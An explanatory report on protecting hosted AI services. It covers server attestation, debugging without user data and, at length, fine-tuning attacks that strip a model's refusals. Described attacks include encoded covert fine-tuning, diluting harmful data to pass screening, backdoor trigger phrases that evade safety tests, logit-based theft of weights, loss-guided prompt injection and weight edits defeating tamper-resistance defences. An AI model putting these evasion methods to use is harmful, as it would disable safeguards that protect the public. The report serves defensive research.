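
Suppose the medicines classifier starts to refuse ordinary questions again. To find out why, an engineer proposes including the first 200 characters of the refused message in each error report. The two reviewers want the fault fixed and think the change is small and reasonable. Three people sign the release, it enters the public log, and every node attests to it correctly. Users' phones then send questions to servers that copy the start of each refused question into an error report, and anyone with access to the reports can read about people's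 illnesses.

No control has technically failed. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* distinguishes which program is running from what that program does. The phone accepts the server when the attestation is genuine and the measurement of the server's program is in the public log. These checks establish which program is running, but not that it keeps conversations private, because neither check depends on what the program does.

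A developer can reduce this risk, though probably not remove it. Before each release, it could send test messages containing unique made-up phrases through the new version and search everything that leaves the machine for those phrases. The test would catch the 200-character change, but it would miss a program that leaks only conversations containing a particular name, unless the testers happened to use that name.

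The developer could also require approval from an outside auditor whose signature the phones check. *Sealed Computation* proposes combining a sealed machine with an auditor, since the people who depend on the machine need a way to verify what it does. An insider would then have to deceive or recruit people at two organisations. The auditor would need the source code and enough time to read it, so the developer would have to choose between delaying urgent security fixes and letting them skip the audit. A reasonable compromise is to let urgent releases through with a short expiry date, after which phones reject them unless the auditor has approved them.

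### Finding faults without a debugger

Engineers have to diagnose most faults on a copy of the system. In the example of the medicines classifier, an engineer might first see that the share of blocked requests rose from 2% to 9% after Tuesday's release. She restores Monday's version, which takes minutes and needs no access to conversations. She then runs Tuesday's version on a test machine, where she may use any debugger, and sends it 500 invented questions about medicines. If it refuses 300 of them, she can find the faulty rule on the test machine.

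Apple similarly provides a simulated node that supports debugging, and it offers researchers access to real nodes in a special research mode. Measurements that leave a production node still need care, and Apple reviews them in several independent layers. It has also published the source code of the filter that checks its logs, which is sensible because an error in the filter would expose data from every node.

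Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000, a test with 10,000 invented conversations has less than a 10% chance of triggering it. Engineers would need about 300,000 to have a 95% chance. In a service with a million conversations a day, the same fault would affect about ten users daily. The best remedy is to let those users send in the failed conversation after seeing what they are about to share. Many won't bother, and people with the most private questions are the least likely to agree.

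Misuse raises the same difficulty, and users who misuse a model won't report themselves. A developer that keeps no conversations can't search them later for users who asked for help with a weapon. Anonymous tokens also make it hard to block a persistent offender. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's system cut off a long-lived token after about 1,000 requests in a day, but they could obtain six such tokens from one device before Apple stopped issuing them. Apple includes the long-lived token in each request so that it can act against abuse in future, but its servers don't check the token's signature, which would weaken any such measure.

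The developer can run a classifier inside the protected machine to check each request and block dangerous ones without anyone seeing them. But if the classifier misses one, analysts cannot find it later in the logs. A service that hides conversations from its own staff therefore depends much more on the classifier blocking dangerous requests, and the model refusing them, when they arrive.

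## Whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning

A model learns during training to refuse dangerous requests, so anyone who can train it further may be able to remove its refusals. Someone using the on-call engineer's console could start such training, and so can customers of AI companies' fine-tuning services.

Researchers have tested hostile fine-tuning on commercial models through customer access, which most developer tools don't offer. They have repeatedly removed most of a model's refusals for about $50 or less per attempt.

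### Why further training can undo refusals

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, some of it about poisons, explosives and computer intrusion. Developers then train it to refuse certain requests, which changes how it responds to a question about nerve agents but leaves much of what it learned about chemistry in the weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that hostile fine-tuning can therefore often succeed by removing the refusals, without teaching the model anything new.

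Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model's replies become more like a set of examples. In its simplest form, each step is

new weights = old weights − η × gradient.

The gradient is the direction in which the model's error on the examples rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in this rule protects the model's refusals, so if none of the examples contains one, training can weaken them without increasing the error on the examples.

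If a model starts its reply to a dangerous question with a refusal 99% of the time, the odds of refusal are 99 to 1, and their natural logarithm is about 4.6. Training that lowers this number by 9.2, to about -4.6, makes the model comply 99% of the time. Such a shift can be easy to produce because refusals usually appear in the first few words of a reply, and a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

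A customer can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that entirely harmless examples could damage the safety training of models that had already learned to follow instructions. If the on-call engineer trained the overcautious model on 500 examples of helpful answers about medicines, she might also make it more willing to explain how to poison someone. Further training can also make a model refuse harmless questions.

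### Four ways to stop a bad training job

The provider of a fine-tuning service can run a classifier on the customer's examples before training and reject any it flags as harmful, or the whole job. This takes few resources and stops careless attackers, but it may turn away a poison control centre whose examples look dangerous. It can also miss a set of examples that each look harmless but together teach the model something harmful.

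During fine-tuning, the provider can add its own examples of dangerous questions paired with refusals. The model's training error then rises if it stops refusing, so training favors keeping the refusals. Too many such examples would teach the model to refuse ordinary questions. Another method limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few words of a reply.

The provider can test the fine-tuned model with harmful questions and release it only if it refuses them. A model with a backdoor can pass this test because it behaves normally until a secret phrase appears in the request. If the phrase is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, so testers have almost no chance of guessing it.

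The provider can also filter the finished model's answers. This filter runs outside the model, so the customer's training can't weaken it. It adds computing costs and blocks some legitimate answers, and it may miss harmful text that the model has written in a code. Someone with access to the developer's console might also switch it off.

### The early attacks

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then answered harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers also found that ordinary, harmless training data could make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

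Providers began to screen training data more carefully, and researchers looked for ways around the screening. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues taught GPT-4 a private code using harmless text, then trained it on harmful requests and answers written in that code. The model then refused harmful requests in plain English but complied with 99% of those written in the code. The screening classifier couldn't detect the encoded harmful examples, safety tests in English found nothing wrong, and a filter on the answers would have had only encoded text to check.

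This attack took a lot of data, about 20,000 harmless examples and 500 harmful ones. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) reports that it also tended to make the model worse at other tasks. A damaged model is less useful to an attacker who wants help with a difficult project, so later researchers tried to remove the refusals without making the model less capable.

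### Attacks on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) trained models to comply with particular jailbreaks in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. They tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, which was already a small, older model.

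The researchers had only customer access. OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the Anthropic model, screened customers' training data, so the researchers hid 100 harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones. Google's service did not screen training data at the time, so its results are not evidence of whether screening would have worked.

The researchers measured the result with StrongREJECT, a test of 60 harmful requests that scores each reply from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1 (as specific and convincing as possible). The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning scored about 0.8 or more on nearly every model. Without fine-tuning, the strong jailbreak prompts they tried scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

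Small changes in the training data made a large difference. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on plain harmful examples. The score rose to 0.7 or more when the researchers added a harmless instruction about writing style to those examples and used the same instruction in the test, though they could not explain why.

Screening still had some value, because it forced the attackers to dilute their data. Gemini 1.5 Flash's harmfulness was about 50 percentage points higher when the researchers trained it on harmful examples alone than when they used a mixture with 2% harmful examples. For the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points, because the diluted attack already worked well. A provider therefore can't keep the same screening threshold for every future model.

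A high StrongREJECT score doesn't prove that an answer is correct. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions for making a toxin could still score well. Murphy and colleagues partly addressed this with a general knowledge test. Three of the four OpenAI models did about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. This suggests that most of the models kept their abilities, but it doesn't show how much practical help they would give a criminal.

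In October 2025, Li, Wang and Li tested an attack on three small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They built the defences themselves, at three stages: a classifier screened the training data, a protective training method was meant to preserve the refusals, and a safety test checked the result. They tried two protective methods, one that added safety examples and one that restricted changes to the first few words, but never both at once.

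The screening classifiers let through 1% to 2% of openly harmful examples, but 79% to 93% of disguised ones. After training, the models gave severely harmful answers to between 81% and 99% of test requests that contained a secret phrase, but to no more than 7% of requests without it, so the safety test had little harm to detect. A filter on the finished model's answers might have caught some of the harm, but the three stages didn't include one.

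The researchers then used OpenAI's live service to attack GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each. They reported success on 96% to 99.5% of requests, at about $6 per attempt. The models' scores on a science test were unchanged.

The measure made it easier for the attack to succeed, because the researchers gave the model five attempts at each request and counted a success if any answer received the worst harmfulness rating. If the attempts were independent, a model that gave such an answer 47% of the time would give at least one in five attempts 96% of the time (1 − 0.53⁵ ≈ 0.96). The result is still a serious failure, since an attacker can also ask five times.

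OpenAI doesn't publish exactly how it checks training jobs, so the live test can't show which defences failed. Li, Wang and Li think OpenAI screened the data with the same model the customer wanted to train. Their early attempts failed because OpenAI rejected the whole job if it flagged a single example. They succeeded after tailoring the data to each model. If they are right about the screening, providers should at least use a different model for it.

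Rejecting the whole job for one bad example is a strict rule. If each of 500 disguised examples had an independent 99% chance of passing, the job would be accepted less than 1% of the time. But by the same arithmetic, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples would reject more than 99% of honest customers' jobs of that size. The provider therefore needs a classifier that makes very few mistakes, and attackers can look for examples that such a classifier reliably accepts.

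### Which models customers can still fine-tune

Providers are retiring the models used in these experiments. Google discontinued Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, along with customers' fine-tuned copies.

Newer models aren't necessarily safer. Murphy and colleagues found several cases where the more recent model seemed easier to corrupt. But Li, Liu and colleagues found that some attacks that edit weights directly worked on earlier models and had much less effect on modern open-weight ones. Success rates measured on older models therefore can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026.

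OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it excluded existing ones that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, and weak demand or the cost of the service could explain the decision just as well as security concerns.

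In May 2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine tuning* listed GPT-5 in a private preview, open to only some subscribers, and the older o4-mini as generally available. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that in this kind of training, the customer supplies a program that scores the model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring program determines what the model learns, so the provider has to check it as well as the examples. Microsoft pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000, but this limit is a hundred times the average cost of the jobs Murphy and colleagues ran on closed models.

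Google offers more fine-tuning. On 20 November 2026, Google Cloud made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. Its announcements that month for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon listed many features but not fine-tuning. Google may add it later, as it did for the previous generation, Gemini 3. In the first half of 2026, a customer posted *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* on Google's forum, asking how to plan a move to Gemini 3 when none of its models could be tuned. By June, Google had released a preview of tuning for two of them.

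Amazon's cloud offers fine-tuning of open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). Screening by Amazon can't do much to stop a determined attacker, who can download the same model and train it elsewhere.

None of these offers lets ordinary customers fine-tune OpenAI's or Google's strongest model. That removes the route the researchers used, but the companies' own staff still need to train those models.

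### From a customer's account to the developer's own tools

Someone with access to the developer's internal fine-tuning interface may face fewer checks than a customer. Staff sometimes have a good reason to train a model on harmful material, for example to make a reduced-refusal model for testing, so the internal service may not screen the data. It may also offer stronger models that the company hasn't released. If outsiders could remove most refusals despite screening, an attacker who faces no screening should find it at least as easy. The experiments are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how easily someone could remove a model's refusals with a stolen internal interface.

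These studies provide much less evidence about whether an attacker could avoid detection and use the resulting model. The researchers used their own accounts and were free to run the models they had trained. An internal fine-tuning service might require a colleague's approval, record every job and keep the new model on a closed test network. An attacker might then trigger an alarm before training finishes, or produce a dangerous model that they can't reach from outside.

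Murphy and colleagues recommend treating the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of an equally capable "evil twin" with no safeguards. This is good advice for open-weight models and for testing what a model could do in the worst case. It goes too far for a model that stays on the provider's machines, because the provider can still filter its answers, suspend the customer's account and delete the fine-tuned copy.

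### What diagnostic numbers give away

Engineers need detailed measurements to find faults in a model, but some of these can help an attacker copy part of the model or manipulate it. Before choosing each token, a language model scores every possible next token, and many APIs have let customers see the probabilities of the most likely ones.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used such probabilities in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also learned the exact internal width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

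The attack uses a simple fact about the final layer, which computes

scores = W × h.

Here h is a list of d numbers that represents the text so far, and W is a fixed table of weights with one row for each possible token and d columns. Babbage's d was 2,048, while a vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same 2,048 columns. Once an attacker has collected 2,048 sufficiently different lists, each new one is a weighted sum of those already collected. The attacker can work out d from this, and can use the lists to recover W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

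One layer isn't enough to run the model, but the attack showed that outsiders could work out some of the weights from answers to ordinary API requests. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them. Because the API showed only a few probabilities at a time, the attack also relied on a feature that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Restricting how customers combine the two features makes the attack much harder, but some honest developers lose a useful way to study the model.

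An internal debugging page might show every score at once, which would spare the attacker most of this work. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and four bytes per score, 2,048 lists of scores take up about 410 megabytes. An attacker could copy them in under six minutes, even if traffic were capped at 10 megabits a second.

Fine-tuning services also produce a training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the example replies. For a single reply, the loss can be the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that reply. If the probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6, and an attacker who sees it fall can tell that the attack is getting closer to working. An attacker who could see only the model's answers would probably notice no difference, since the model would still give some other reply 99% of the time.

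In *Fun-tuning* (2025), Labunets, Pandya and colleagues used the loss values from Google's fine-tuning service to improve prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. They compared candidate texts by their loss values and gradually refined them. The resulting attacks succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time on Google's Gemini models. Because the researchers used the service only to measure loss, checking the finished model for missing refusals would not have revealed the attack.

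Google can't simply hide the numbers, because honest customers need them to see whether their training is working. In March 2026, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* still explained how to view tuning metrics and get further metrics on a validation dataset of the customer's choice. A provider could round the values or report only averages over many examples. A 5% increase in the probability of a reply lowers its loss by only about 0.05, and rounding to the nearest whole number would usually hide that change. But an engineer trying to find out why a training job had stalled would miss these small changes too.

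### Models trained to resist tampering

Filters and account bans can't stop someone who has a model's weights, so some researchers try to make the model's refusals survive further training.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method by Tamirisa and colleagues, rehearses the attack in advance. During training, the developer takes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples and measures how harmful it becomes. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Over many rounds, the training tries to minimise

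average harmfulness after simulated attacks + λ × loss of ordinary ability.

A larger λ preserves more of the model's usefulness but leaves less room to improve its resistance. The method also takes a lot of computation because each training step includes several simulated attack steps. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, training ran for 750 steps with 4 to 16 attack steps in each, for a total of at least 3,000 attack steps.

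Another method, SEAM, makes harmful training damage the model's other abilities. Let g_harm be the gradient for harmful examples and g_good the gradient for ordinary ones. A small harmful training step changes the error on ordinary tasks by approximately

−η × (g_harm · g_good).

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful training and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. Their product is then negative, so making the model more harmful increases its error on ordinary tasks. An attacker who kept training would end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but lacks the competence to carry them out well.

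Kuo and colleagues tested both methods in May 2026 with attacks that need no training. The most effective attack identified an internal signal associated with refusal and edited the weights to suppress it. This avoided SEAM's trap, which depends on the attacker taking training steps. Starting the model's reply with a few cooperative words usually had a much smaller effect, although it worked better on small models.

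The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, answered before and after the weight edit.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model with SEAM | Model with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarize their results, which include smaller models, as a rise in failure rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. This fits most of them, but TAR already had a 29% failure rate on HarmBench before any attack. Its rate after the attack is uncertain, because the paper gives 33% in its main comparison and 77% in a later one that it describes as using the same search.

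The researchers tried up to 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted a success if any worked. A single version chosen in advance sometimes did worse. Against SEAM, it succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests but only 8% of HarmBench requests. With ten chosen versions, the figures rose to 96% and 93%. An attacker would have to try several versions, which is a modest obstacle for someone who already has the weights.

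In TAR's defence, it was built to resist fine-tuning, and it still reduced a different attack's success rate on BeaverTails from 85% to 26%. That is useful if it discourages casual misuse, but a thief can choose the attack and keep trying in private for months. Kuo and colleagues proposed adding the weight edit to the attacks simulated in training, and found that this lowered success rates by 10% to 20%. Even if that means 20 percentage points, a 96% success rate would fall only to 76%.

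Kuo and colleagues found that the defences also generally made models worse at following harmless instructions. A developer might accept this for a model it plans to publish, but it has less reason to weaken a model that stays on its own machines, where it can use other protections.

Li, Liu and colleagues found that a defence applied at one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another. Murphy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown any tamper-resistant safeguard to be robust. The 2026 results give little reason to change that judgement for methods that leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights.

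### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can also try to keep the knowledge out of the model. To test this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. An attacker who removed such a model's refusals would still get little information about the subject from it.

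The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The researchers measured this as more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after pretraining. 300 million tokens is about 225 million words, or more than 2,000 long books. An attacker would have to collect that much suitable text, instead of writing ten examples in which the model agrees to help.

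Filtering also took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But a model that has read little about dangerous viruses may be less useful for related work, such as developing vaccines or investigating outbreaks. The developer could train a separate model for approved laboratories, but would then have to protect that model's weights more carefully.

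The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them in the conversation. A thief could paste in the right scientific papers or connect the model to a search engine, and a capable model might then fill in some of the gaps by reasoning. The experiment used fairly small models, so it can't show how well a much stronger one could do this.

The developer also has to decide what to filter out of the training data before starting an expensive training run. If the filter misses an important collection of papers, the surest remedy is to train the model again. Choosing what to filter is easier for biological weapons, where much of the dangerous material is specialised, than for hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. A company can't remove the material that teaches those skills and still sell a good coding assistant.
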